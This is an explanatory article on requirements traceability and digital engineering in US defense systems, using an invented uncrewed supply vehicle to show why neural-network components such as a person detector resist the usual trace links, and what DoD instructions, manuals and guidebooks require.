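# Can requirements traceability in defense systems engineering handle learned components?

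## What do traceability and digital engineering do in a defense program?

Requirements traceability means recording, for every requirement on a system, where it came from, which part of the design meets it, and what evidence shows that the finished system satisfies it. It is part of systems engineering, the discipline of specifying, designing, building and maintaining a complex system as a whole. Defense programs rely on it heavily because the government office that buys a vehicle or an aircraft usually did not design it, and the contractor that did bought many of the parts from other suppliers. These parties agree on written requirements, and the trace records let the buyer check the product against them.

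Digital engineering is the US military's name for keeping those records, and the design itself, in connected computer models instead of documents. Both practices were developed for hardware and hand-written software. Newer systems also contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behavior comes from training on data instead of from written rules. Whether trace records can cover a learned component depends on what they do for an ordinary one.

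### Requirements and derived requirements

A requirement is a written statement of what a system or part must do, phrased so that someone can check it. By convention it contains the word "shall", and many engineers write it to a fixed pattern. *Digital Requirements Engineering with an INCOSE-Derived SysML Meta-Model* (Wheaton and Herber, 2024) describes a pattern with four slots for who shall do what, how well, and under what condition. Its example is a spacecraft that shall collect between 0.5 and 1 kg of asteroid soil in its sample-collection mode. Without the mass range, which fills the "how well" slot, a tester could not decide whether the spacecraft had passed.

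Consider an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries supplies along tracks where people also walk. (The vehicle and all its numbers are inventions, for illustration.) Its specification contains a requirement with the label SYS-12: while driving itself at any speed up to 20 km/h, the vehicle shall stop before striking a person in its path. No single part can do that. A camera and a neural network have to detect the person and send a stop message. A brake controller, which is a small computer running conventional software, has to turn the message into a brake command, and the brakes have to slow the vehicle. Each part needs a requirement of its own, and engineers get these derived requirements by working out what the whole demands of each part. Here the working is a stopping-distance formula:

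d = v (t_detect + t_brake) + v² / 2a

In it, v is the speed, t_detect the time the detector takes to report a person, t_brake the time from the stop message to full braking, and a the deceleration. At 20 km/h, or 5.6 meters per second, suppose the detector takes 0.5 seconds, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to come on fully, and the vehicle then slows at 4 m/s². It travels about 3.9 meters before full braking and another 3.9 while slowing down, a little under 8 meters in all. With some margin, the engineers write three derived requirements:

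- DET-1: the detector shall report a person in the vehicle's path within 0.5 seconds of the person coming within 10 meters.
- BRK-1: the brake system shall reach full braking within 0.2 seconds of a stop message.
- BRK-2: the brakes shall slow the loaded vehicle at 4 m/s² or more on dry gravel.

The calculation also shows a gap in SYS-12, since no brakes can stop in time for a person who steps out one meter ahead. A careful team would add the distance to the parent requirement.

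The Object Management Group's specification for version 1.7 of the modeling language SysML gives a similar derivation, in which a requirement on a vehicle's acceleration leads, after analysis, to requirements on engine power, vehicle weight and body drag. The specification distinguishes this from decomposition, which only divides the text of a requirement, as when "the system shall do A, B and C" becomes three sentences. A derivation depends on an analysis, which can be wrong. For example, if the vehicle meets wet clay that allows a deceleration of only 2 m/s², it needs about 11.6 meters to stop, and it can strike a person even though the detector, the controller and the brakes have each passed their own tests.

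### What the links are for

A trace link is a record that connects a requirement to its source, to the design element that meets it, or to the evidence that it is met. Engineers follow these links in both directions, for different reasons.

Following the trace links downward shows whether everything required is being built. A reviewer starts at SYS-12 and considers whether DET-1, BRK-1 and BRK-2 are together enough to satisfy it. NASA, which follows the same discipline, wants someone independent to make this check if possible, and if the lower requirements do not fully address the parent, another requirement has to cover the rest.

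Following the links upward shows whether each item has a reason to exist. NASA has reviewers check that each requirement is necessary to meet its parent, and consider the worst that could happen without it. An unexplained feature costs money, and in a weapon or a vehicle it may also do something nobody wanted. Some requirements have no parent because they come from a design decision. For example, if the team puts the detector and the brake controller on separate computers, the cable between them can fail, so the controller needs a rule for what to do when messages stop arriving. That rule has no parent in SYS-12, which doesn't mention cables. NASA calls such requirements self-derived and accepts them, but treats any other requirement without a parent as a sign of a mistake.

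The links matter most when something changes. If the army later wants the vehicle to drive itself at 30 km/h, the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 14.5 meters, and a detector that reports people at 10 meters is no longer good enough. The timing of the brake controller may still be fine. The links let an engineer list what to re-examine, so the team doesn't have to rely on memory. Requirements tools automate part of this. *Developing a Unified Verification and Validation Activity Standard at JPL* (2026) describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory configured the commercial tool Jama to flag linked items as suspect whenever a related item changes, and to show missing links as gaps in verification. An engineer still has to decide whether a flagged change matters.

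### The verification matrix

Verification is the formal confirmation that a system meets its specified requirements, and NASA names four methods for it: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. The plan and the results go into a verification matrix, a table that gives each requirement its method, its evidence and its status. NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix* restricts the table to "shall" statements, each with a unique identifier and the document it came from, and advises engineers to settle on a way of verifying a requirement while they are still writing it. Four rows for the vehicle might look like this:

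| ID | Requirement | Source | Method | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEH-7 | The vehicle shall have an emergency-stop button on each side. | Safety specification | Inspection | Signed checklist, photographs | Met |
| BRK-6 | The brake discs shall stay below 400 °C during ten full stops in a row. | System specification | Analysis | Report on a heat-flow model | Met |
| VEH-15 | One person shall be able to release the brakes by hand with the power off. | Maintenance plan | Demonstration | Video of a mechanic doing it | Met |
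| BRK-2 | The brakes shall slow the loaded vehicle at 4 m/s² or more on dry gravel. | SYS-12 | Test | Instrumented runs on a track | Open |

Inspection means looking at the product or measuring it without running it. Analysis predicts the result by calculation or simulation. In its guidance on the companion activity of validation (checking that a product suits the people who will use it), NASA describes analysis as generally the choice when no prototype or finished product is available. Demonstration means operating the product to show that it does what is required, with little or no instrumentation. Testing also involves operating the product, but under controlled conditions and with measurements to compare against a limit.

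The matrix covers requirement and evidence. For software a program also wants the steps between. NASA has its software projects maintain links, the exact set depending on the class of software, from higher-level requirements to software requirements, then to design components, code and verification, with further links to hazards and to recorded failures. The vehicle's brake controller fits the pattern without strain. The engineers divide BRK-1's 0.2 seconds into 0.15 for the hydraulics and 0.05 for the software, and the rest of the chain follows:

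| Part | System requirement | Derived requirement | Software requirement | Design component and code | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake controller | SYS-12: stop before striking a person at up to 20 km/h | BRK-1: full braking within 0.2 s of a stop message | BCS-4: the software shall command full brake pressure within 0.05 s of receiving a stop message | Stop-message handler; file brake.c, function on_stop() | TC-31: 10,000 stop messages on a test bench; longest delay 0.038 s; pass |
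| Person detector | | | | | |

Anyone can follow the links in this row in either direction. The function on_stop() is a few lines long, and one line sets the brake command to its maximum. An engineer who doubts the link can open the file and see why the requirement holds, while the bench test checks the timing. Someone who wants to delete on_stop() years later can follow the links up to SYS-12 and find out what it is for.

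### The same links in SysML

A traceability matrix in a spreadsheet stores only names, so if the file brake.c is deleted, the cell containing "brake.c" stays the same. SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, is a standard notation for a system's requirements, structure, behavior and constraints. In a SysML model, the requirement and the design element are both objects, linked by a typed relation. Most tracing uses five of these relations.

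*Derive* connects BRK-1 to SYS-12. *Satisfy* connects a design element to the requirement it is meant to meet, so the stop-message handler satisfies BCS-4. *Verify* connects a test case to a requirement, and the test case can return a verdict, as when TC-31 verifies BCS-4 and returns a pass. *Refine* links a requirement to something that clarifies it, such as a diagram of the sequence from camera image to brake command. *Allocate* assigns one kind of element to another, typically a function to the part that will perform it. OMG expects a more concrete relation to follow an allocation, which suits the early weeks of a design, when a team knows which part will perform a function but not yet how. SysML also has a catch-all relation, *trace*, but OMG calls its meaning "quite weak" and recommends against mixing it with the others.

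In OMG's wording, a modeler uses the *satisfy* relation to specify the elements "that are intended to satisfy the requirement". The relation records an intention and doesn't prove that the design meets the requirement, so a completely linked model can still describe a vehicle that hits people. The modeler may attach a rationale, such as a pointer to an analysis report that explains why the design should work, and the *verify* relation adds evidence. For the brake controller, an engineer can read the code to check whether it does what was intended, so the *satisfy* relation's lack of proof does little harm.

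Wheaton and Herber, who applied their extension of SysML to two system models at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, report that SysML lacks the approval workflows, audit logs and change management of a dedicated requirements tool. Many organizations therefore keep the official requirements in such a tool and copy them into the model, but information can be lost in copying.

Version 2 of the language addresses some of this. In July 2025, OMG announced that it had approved version 2 and a standard programming interface through which other tools can query and update a model (*Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification*, 2025). OMG (2025) has listed version 2.0 as a formal specification since September 2025. A requirement in version 2 is a kind of constraint, so a modeler can combine its text with logic that a computer can evaluate (*Towards Formalising Stakeholder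 Context using SysML v2*, 2026). The limit of 0.05 seconds in BCS-4 can then be an expression that software compares with a value in the design. Version 2 also replaces stereotypes, the version 1 labels that give a model element extra meaning and fields, with a metadata mechanism. Wheaton and Herber expected in 2024 that wide adoption would take years, so programs will probably work with both versions for some time.

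### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Digital Engineering Strategy* (2018) called for a move to models because acquisition engineering was often "document-intensive and stove-piped", which made development slow and systems hard to change. One of the strategy's five goals was an authoritative source of truth, the controlled set of models and data that a program treats as its official technical record. This record holds the current state and history of the technical baseline, which is an approved, frozen version against which the program controls changes. A change to the record should reach every affected part of the design.

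The digital thread is the set of connections that lets people use that record across a system's life. For example, a tester on the vehicle program who opens TC-31 should see the current wording of BCS-4 and the exact software version under test.

The Department of Defense then issued binding policy in *DoD Instruction 5000.97 Digital Engineering* (2023), which took effect on December 21, 2023. Programs that start after that date "will incorporate digital engineering" unless the official with decision authority over the program grants an exception. Older programs "may" do so when it is practical, beneficial and affordable, "but are not required to do so". The instruction is the authoritative document, but official paraphrases of it have been firmer. In the department's own *Summary of DoD Instruction 5000.97, "Digital Engineering"* (2023), older programs "should" adopt the practice to the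 maximum extent possible, and Simms (2024) used nearly the same words in *Digital Transformation of Systems Engineering*, a Pentagon briefing to industry.

The instruction leaves even new programs some discretion. Programs "will" keep their digital models under version control and "will" have them verified, validated and accredited for their intended use, but the models only "should be traceable from operational capabilities through requirements, design constructs, production, test" and on into training and sustainment. Program managers must "consider" digital threads and the other main elements, and may record that one does not apply. The instruction is stricter about contracts. Program managers must require models, digital artifacts and data sets as deliverables, and make sure that the government gets rights consistent with the program's intellectual property strategy in the models and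 artifacts. Without those rights, the government might not be allowed to open the file named in the code cell of the brake controller's row.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88 Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) requires a systems engineering plan for major programs and for programs in the two acquisition categories below them, unless the responsible authority waives it. The plan must cover requirements traceability, establish a digital authoritative source of truth, and include a digital engineering plan with several kinds of diagram, including the block definition diagrams used in SysML. The program's change control must also provide traceability from mission capability to system requirements to performance measures, with an audit trail of design decisions.

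The Department of War's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2026), a January overview published under the department's newer name, still lists both instructions as the governing references. According to the overview, digital engineering "does not replace systems engineering but moves the activities into the digital ...". Moving a requirement into a digital model does not make it traceable if nobody could trace it on paper. Instruction 5000.97 mentions AI only in its list of duties for the department's chief digital and AI officer, and AI-specific test policy is in other documents.

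### Neural networks in brief

The person detector takes in a camera image, which to a computer is a grid of numbers, and puts out boxes around the people it finds, each with a score between 0 and 1. If a box in the vehicle's path scores above a threshold that the engineers have picked, the vehicle's software sends the stop message. Between image and boxes lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

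y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable number that people usually count as a weight. The output y becomes an input to units in the next layer. A detector of this kind typically has millions of weights.

The network's weights get their values from training, not from an engineer's choice. Engineers collect images, and people mark where each person appears. The weights usually start out random or come from a network trained for another task. A training program runs a batch of images through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the human marks. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. The program moves each weight slightly in that direction and takes the next batch, repeating this many thousands of times.

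Before they begin, the engineers divide their images into three sets. They use the training data to adjust the network's weights. They use the validation data not to adjust the weights but to compare versions of the network, decide when to stop training, and set the threshold. They use the test data only at the end, to estimate how the finished network will do on images it has never processed. This estimate is fair only if the sets stay separate. If a team keeps adjusting the network until the test score improves, it is using the test data as validation data. If neighboring frames of one video end up in both the training and test sets, the network will look better than it is.

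The detector still includes some ordinary code, a short program that runs the network. Any programmer can follow it, because it only multiplies, adds and applies the fixed function. The weights make it a person detector, and with a different file of weights the same program could detect trucks. An engineer can print out every weight, but no single weight stands for "person" or for "10 meters". If the detector misses people who are lying down, there is no line of code to correct. The usual remedy is to add images of people lying down and train again, which changes weights throughout the network, including those behind detections that were already right. An engineer can therefore trace BCS-4 to on_stop(), but can trace DET-1 only to the whole file of weights.

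## Where does the chain of links break when a component is learned?

The table that traced the brake controller from SYS-12 to a bench test had a second row, for the person detector, with nothing in it. A team with a deadline could fill it in within the hour:

| Part | System requirement | Derived requirement | Software requirement | Design component and code | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
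| Person detector | SYS-12: stop before striking a person at up to 20 km/h | DET-1: report a person in the path within 0.5 s of the person coming within 10 m | PDS-1: the software shall mark every person in the camera image | Neural network; files run.py and weights.bin | TC-52: 5,000 test images of people; 4,900 marked |

Every cell has an entry, so a requirements tool would show no gaps. DET-1 doesn't specify the statistics needed to decide whether 4,900 out of 5,000 is a pass. Even with a perfect score, an engineer would learn much less from this row than from the brake controller's row.

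In a short piece for the workshop collection *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Borg, Englund and Durán asked what such a row should contain. They asked whether a carmaker that traces the requirement to stop for pedestrians to a neural network needs links that "penetrate" the network and point to specific parts of it. They listed three other places where a trace might end: a "safety cage" around the network, a human-readable model of it, or the training examples. They left the choice open. The explanation of why the usual endpoint fails comes largely from two later documents, one about cars and one written for Britain's defense laboratory.

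### Nobody can write down what a person looks like

A programmer can tell from BCS-4 what on_stop() has to do with any stop message that arrives, but PDS-1 doesn't provide comparable guidance because it doesn't specify which arrangements of pixels are people.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, checked every software development requirement in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, against machine learning. The standard assumes that engineers can completely specify each component's safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki hold that for a component that recognizes people, only a partial specification of behavior is possible. In their terms, a complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, and a partial one leaves some outputs open. For a classifier F that takes an image I and answers yes or no, a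 partial specification can contain two kinds of rule:

- Sufficient condition: if I meets the condition, then F(I) = yes.
- Necessary condition: if F(I) = yes, then I meets the condition.

Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian is a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. Their necessary condition is a height under eight feet. A detector could satisfy both rules and still miss everyone in a wheelchair, or classify every fence post as a pedestrian. The rules also have what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem, because they define "pedestrian" in terms of legs and heads, which nobody can specify in pixels either.

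They reject the training set as a replacement for a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases and a training set covers only the cases in it. They advise asking first whether the job needs learning at all. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" does, and engineers can program it with laser or radar sensors. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the second requirement covers the first. That might work for the supply vehicle on bare gravel. Where tall grass hangs over the track, the vehicle would keep stopping for grass, and the team would again need a detector that can tell people from plants.

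Later work has mostly confirmed this. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 studies and found more kinds of difficulty in specification than in any other area. One of its examples is a pedestrian detector.

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks from plain-language specifications, with no training data. They proved 12 of 15 networks exact on a stated set of inputs. One of them applies the checksum rule for card numbers, and the proof covers all 10¹⁶ possible strings of 16 digits. Another, which works out the day of the week, was at first off by one day for every date because a single constant was 4 instead of 5. Because the calendar has a complete specification, the researchers could locate the error and fix it as they would in ordinary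 software. The detector's trouble therefore begins with the lack of a specification, not with the use of a neural network. That lack is also why the team trained the detector in the first place.

### All the links end at the same file

The entry "weights.bin" in the detector's row would be equally correct for any other requirement on the detector. If the team adds DET-2 (the detector shall report people lying down) and DET-3 (the detector shall not report the vehicle's own shadow), both would also link to weights.bin.

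Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), working for the British consultancy Adelard, treated this as a defect in the safety argument. They wrote templates for Dstl, the UK's defense science laboratory, for arguing that an autonomous system with machine learning is safe. The templates exclude systems with any autonomous ability to fight. With experts at two workshops, they collected "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim in the argument. One was that the traceability of requirements to machine learning is unclear, which undermines the claim that the requirements are well defined. A team can trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but typically not to the lines of code or network elements that deal with a particular issue. The team can therefore show that the network handles single examples, but not that it meets the requirement in general.

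TC-31 sent the brake controller 10,000 stop messages, and an engineer who has read on_stop() has good reason to expect the next one to work too. The detector contains nothing an engineer could read that would give similar reason to expect the result on the 5,000 images in TC-52 to hold for the next image.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest tracing more test cases to each requirement, and rewriting requirements to state which cases the component can and can't detect. They concede that these changes may reduce the doubt without removing it, and that narrower requirements can make the system less useful.

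Aviation engineers have reached the same view. A Collins Aerospace slide deck (2023) calls traceability objectives "irrelevant" for machine learning because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that trace to specific requirements. Paul, Prince and colleagues (July 2026) wrote more cautiously in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that it is "not always possible" to identify parts of a network and trace them back. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored their study, but it isn't FAA policy.

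Some writers blame randomness instead. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report, CoDANN II, in which the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also argues that traceability assumes the same output for the same input, which a neural network doesn't provide. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) cites a similar argument by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, that machine learning breaks the usual sequence of specification and checking because it is probabilistic. The point about outputs is wrong for a detector like this one. Once training has fixed the weights, the same image gives the same boxes, apart from small rounding differences between processors. The detector is as repeatable as the brake controller, even though the evidence about it is statistical. Making it more repeatable would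 still leave nothing to link DET-1 to.

Could researchers find the missing parts after training? Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the observation that a network's weights have no obvious division into parts. Their method writes each table of weights W as a sum of very simple tables:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. An optimization program searches for terms that add up to the original weights, only a few of which matter for any given input. It then switches off the supposedly unneeded terms in the combinations most likely to spoil the output, and favors terms that pass this test. The researchers applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights and found groups of terms with recognizable functions, such as closing brackets. They also edited the part involved in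 predicting emotions by hand, and the model changed as they expected.

This revises the claim that nobody can divide up the weights. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), demonstrations of this kind reach about 100 million weights, so the vehicle's detector may not be too large. But the demonstration was on text, and other ways of reading a network's internals have proved fragile. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested a common technique, which is to train a simpler stand-in network and list its 20 most active features. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between the old and new lists (shared features divided by all features on either list) fell to between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst layer, depending on the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also warns that small changes to the input can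 break the match between a network and the circuit that supposedly explains it, and proposes proofs to restore it.

Even a stable division would leave the link weak. Suppose engineers found a group of terms that responds to upright human outlines. That would help explain how the detector finds standing people, but it would not show that the detector finds everyone DET-1 covers, because nobody can specify in pixels who that includes.

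### Running all the code shows little

Conventional software has a second safeguard, which catches behavior that no requirement specifies. Testers run the tests they derived from the requirements and measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code ran. Code that never ran is either unnecessary or a sign of a missing requirement. If a programmer left a maintenance function in brake.c that releases the brakes on a certain message, none of the requirement-based tests would call it. The coverage report would show that the function never ran, and someone would ask what it was for.

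The detector's run.py passes this check immediately. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Yet the detector could still contain an unintended function. Suppose most of the people in the training images wore high-visibility vests, and training produced weights that respond mainly to vests. The detector would then miss people in ordinary coats and stop for a vest on a fence. There would be no unused code to reveal this, and a reviewer who read every line of run.py would find nothing wrong.

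Salay and Czarnecki put numbers on this loss. They took the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and calculated what share would still apply:

| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

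Testing still works almost entirely when nobody can read the implementation, as long as there is a specification to test against. Reviews and inspections mostly do not. The person detector has neither a readable implementation nor a specification to test against, a combination that was not scored.

Paul and colleagues had to address this because their assurance method requires that any part of a product beyond its intended behavior do no unacceptable harm. Their invented test case is a network that steers an aircraft toward the runway centerline after landing. They could not sort the network into needed and unneeded parts, so they asked engineers to list the ways it could fail and to counter each with a requirement on the network or on equipment that uses its output. One such requirement is that the flight management system announce a failure when its three position inputs disagree for ten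 cycles in a row. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete, and that there is always a chance the network will give a wrong answer to a normal input it was not trained on.

### A small change can have effects anywhere

Patrick Mäder, in the collection by Antoniol and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 71 people did programming tasks on two existing software projects. With trace links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. A programmer can follow such links straight to the right place in the code.

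For the detector, the links offer no such place. Suppose the team adds 500 images of people lying down and trains further. When a training step reduces the loss L(x) on one image x, the output f for some other image x′ changes, to a first approximation, by

Δf(x′) ≈ −η ∇f(x′) · ∇L(x)

Here η is the step size, and each ∇ is a list of how strongly the quantity after it depends on each weight. The product is zero only if the two lists are perpendicular. Otherwise, a training step on a person lying in the grass also shifts the output for a person standing at dusk, which can improve or worsen it. After thousands of such steps, the new version might find 80 more of the people lying down but miss 20 of the people at dusk that the old version found, and its overall score would go up.

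In conventional software, a change in one place can also affect another. A slow new line in one function can delay another function and break a timing requirement, but engineers can usually follow such effects through the code. When weights.bin changes, a requirements tool correctly flags every requirement and test result linked to the detector as suspect, so the flags don't help the engineer decide where to look. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues list this entanglement as a difficulty of specification, since a minor change can drastically alter other requirements.

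Bloomfield and colleagues propose retesting after each change to find out what it affected. This is practical for stored images, because a computer can rerun all 5,000 in minutes. Repeating the field trials costs far more, and neither kind of test can reveal a loss of performance in conditions it doesn't include.

### Materials, purchased software and drivers

A program manager might object that defense engineering has never had complete specifications for everything it uses, so a neural network should not have to meet a higher standard. Engineers don't specify where each grain of steel lies in a brake disc. They break samples, calculate a strength that nearly all of the material will exceed, and keep the load well below it. The program may accept a commercial operating system for the vehicle based on its tests and its record elsewhere, without ever seeing the source code. If a soldier drove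 the vehicle, the army would rely on training, a driving test and limits on working hours, with no written rule for recognizing pedestrians.

For some networks, the chain of links doesn't break. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins gave the FAA the network's design, training data, operating domain and test results, and the two agreed on a way to certify it within existing processes. The FAA has also told industry which properties of a finished network it wants measured, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This is similar to how an engineer qualifies a batch of steel. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) goes further for functions with a formal definition of the right answer. Engineers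 round the inputs to a grid, compare the network with the right answer at every allowed point, and correct every discrepancy, so it hardly matters that nobody can read the weights.

The person detector is different because of its inputs. Even a small grayscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Most are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to check, so testers have to sample. They also have no formal right answer to compare the results with.

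Engineers sample steel too, but they can use physics to connect the samples. If the vehicle stops in 3.9 meters of braking from 20 km/h and in about 1 meter from 10 km/h, they can calculate the distance from 15 km/h with the stopping formula and confirm it with a couple of extra runs. No comparable law connects a detector's result for a person in sunlight at 10 meters with its result for a person under an umbrella at dusk. Bezzecchi and colleagues' claim that a network responds consistently to similar inputs is fair on average, but there are sharp exceptions. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single earlier word with a synonym changed the next word predicted by GPT-2, an early language model, in 21% of cases. A camera network works on different inputs and may be steadier, but its designers have no formula for predicting where its output will jump. Steel can also fail suddenly, but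 engineers manage that risk with measurable warning signs, such as the length of a crack.

Purchased software looks like the closer match, and Borg, Englund and Durán expected to learn most from research on building safety-critical systems out of software components. Like the detector, it fails abruptly, and testing alone has never been enough to rule that out. But its supplier can have a specification, readable source code and the links between them, and a buyer who needs more assurance can pay for access. The detector's supplier doesn't have those links. Access to the weights is still worth paying for, because some methods of proof depend on it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites a collision-avoidance network that researchers checked against exact safety properties, and notes that the technique requires the complete architecture and weights.

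The comparison with a human driver is probably the weakest, though it is the most tempting. A driving test is short because examiners can assume that someone who recognizes pedestrians in town will also recognize them in a field or carrying a ladder. A network that passes the same test may rely on vests to recognize pedestrians. Every vehicle with the same weights will also miss the same person in the same scene, whereas drivers make different mistakes. Unlike a network, a driver can answer for a decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA warns against treating AI as a person for this reason, and wants designers and developers to be accountable.

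The manager can still limit how the component is used, as regulators do. Europe's aviation safety agency will at first accept no learned components at the two highest levels of criticality. But a limit on operating conditions works only if something detects when the vehicle has exceeded it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even their proven networks give wrong answers without any warning when inputs fall outside the stated range. Their calendar network, for example, returns a weekday even for a date that doesn't exist. A line of ordinary code can reject such a date before it reaches the network. Rejecting an image because the dust is too thick for the detector is harder, and may require another learned component.

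## What does US defense guidance ask for?

The Pentagon's binding instruction on digital engineering barely mentions AI, so a program office that wants an official rule for the person detector's row has to look mainly to the Pentagon's test offices. Engineers do developmental testing while they build a system, to find problems and check technical requirements. Independent military testers do operational testing under realistic conditions, to find out whether troops can carry out their missions with the system. The Pentagon has a binding manual on operational testing of AI, but its main documents on developmental testing of AI are guidebooks, which programs do not have to follow. The manual does not require programs to link a requirement such as DET-1 to anything inside a neural network.

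### What the manual makes mandatory

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Department of Defense buys through any of its acquisition pathways. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how well its weapons work. The manual's procedures concentrate on supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples labeled with the right answers, as the person detector did. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The department plans to update it when test procedures for these mature. If a later version of the vehicle steered itself with a network trained by reinforcement learning, the manual would still cover the detector but not the steering.

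The manual's wording varies in force, and the activity closest to making a trace link is optional:

| Activity | Force | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Map the model's capabilities to operational and system requirements | May | Record how the detector's results in dust bear on SYS-12 |
| Test the model together with the rest of the system | Must | Run the detector with the brake controller, on the vehicle's own computer |
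| Write a plan for managing and validating the data | Must | State where the images came from and what they leave out |
| Put data cards and model cards in the test strategy | Must | List the tracks and seasons in the images, and the detector's known weaknesses |
| Withhold some test data from the developer | Must | Keep a set of images that the contractor never receives |
| Set criteria for testing again after fielding | Must | Name the events, such as a new camera, that call for new trials |

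The mapping is on a list of things that testing of the model "may include". A program has to test the model somehow, but it can leave out the mapping and still comply. If it includes the mapping, there is no minimum standard to meet. One line connecting the whole detector to SYS-12 would be enough, and the team already has that line in its table. Another optional item is to repeat the training until the model reaches the performance defined in the program's requirements. This works only if the requirements give a number the model can reach. PDS-1 requires the software to mark every person, so the team would have no point at which to stop training.

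Mandatory testing of the whole system can expose a broken link. Evaluators have to consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model for different hardware. Suppose the contractor tested weights.bin on a large computer and then rounded the weights to fit the network in the vehicle. The 4,900 correct images in TC-52 would then be evidence about the original file rather than the one used in the vehicle.

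A data card is a short document that describes a dataset, including its sources, labeling and intended use. A model card describes a trained model, including its measured performance and limits. The program's test strategy "must" include both, but a separate passage on data management mentions such documents only "as necessary". A program manager would be unwise to rely on the looser wording, since reviewers can look for the cards in the test strategy.

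The Department of Defense also adds a fourth dataset to the usual training, validation and test sets. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set, but only the testers hold this independent set, which has no images in common with the others. It has to represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and mix familiar conditions with new ones. If the contractor collected its images in summer, for example, the testers might use photographs from a forest track in winter. Withholding the independent set keeps the contractor from tuning its network to the test, but also limits what the contractor can do with a trace link. If the evidence for DET-1 includes results on the independent set, the contractor's engineers can follow the link to a score but cannot open the images to see which people the detector missed.

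The program manager must ensure that testers have access to the contractor's records, including the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. Test organizations also work with the program manager on contract terms for access to the trained weights and training settings.

The manual requires a plan for the period after fielding, with criteria that trigger new tests. Test plans must state when and how often the model is trained and which tests to repeat afterwards. Each program chooses its own criteria. The vehicle team could decide to rerun the stored images when weights.bin changes and repeat the field trials when the camera changes.

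### Advice on requirements

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) treats AI as a design choice that should not be an explicit capability requirement. For example, the army should ask for a supply vehicle that stops for people, and let the designers decide whether that takes a neural network, a laser scanner or both. The designers can still choose to detect every obstacle with conventional software. This approach also means that the learned component first appears below the capability requirement, in trace links that the program's own engineers have to make.

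Testers have traditionally checked that requirements are testable. For AI, the department also wants them to check that the necessary testing is feasible and affordable, because small changes in conditions can change a model's results. Suppose SYS-12 had to hold for every combination of five light levels, four kinds of weather, six surfaces and ten kinds of clothing. Testing all 1,200 combinations with 20 field runs each would be possible in principle, but few programs could afford 24,000 runs.

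The department also expects AI to change how programs settle their requirements during development. With fuller measurements, a program might accept a result below one threshold in exchange for a better result on another, as long as the mission still succeeds. For example, DET-1 gives the detector 0.5 seconds from the moment a person comes within 10 meters. A slower network might need 0.8 seconds but start from 12 meters. At 20 km/h, the vehicle would then stop in about 9.4 meters, leaving 2.6 meters to spare compared with about 2.3 under the original figures. The slower detector would be slightly safer even though it fails DET-1's time limit. To accept it responsibly, the engineers have to rewrite DET-1 and follow its link up to the stopping calculation. Good links above the network therefore matter more when programs can trade one requirement against another.

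A measurable requirement can also work against the mission. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical agent detector whose specification or contractor incentives reward a high probability of detecting an attack. Training then heavily penalizes missed attacks, which tends to increase false alarms, possibly until troops can't use the detector. A complete set of trace links would not reveal the problem, because the model would meet its requirement. Someone has to check whether the requirement follows from the mission, and the department wants testers to help check this early. It also warns against requirements that only compare a model with a human.

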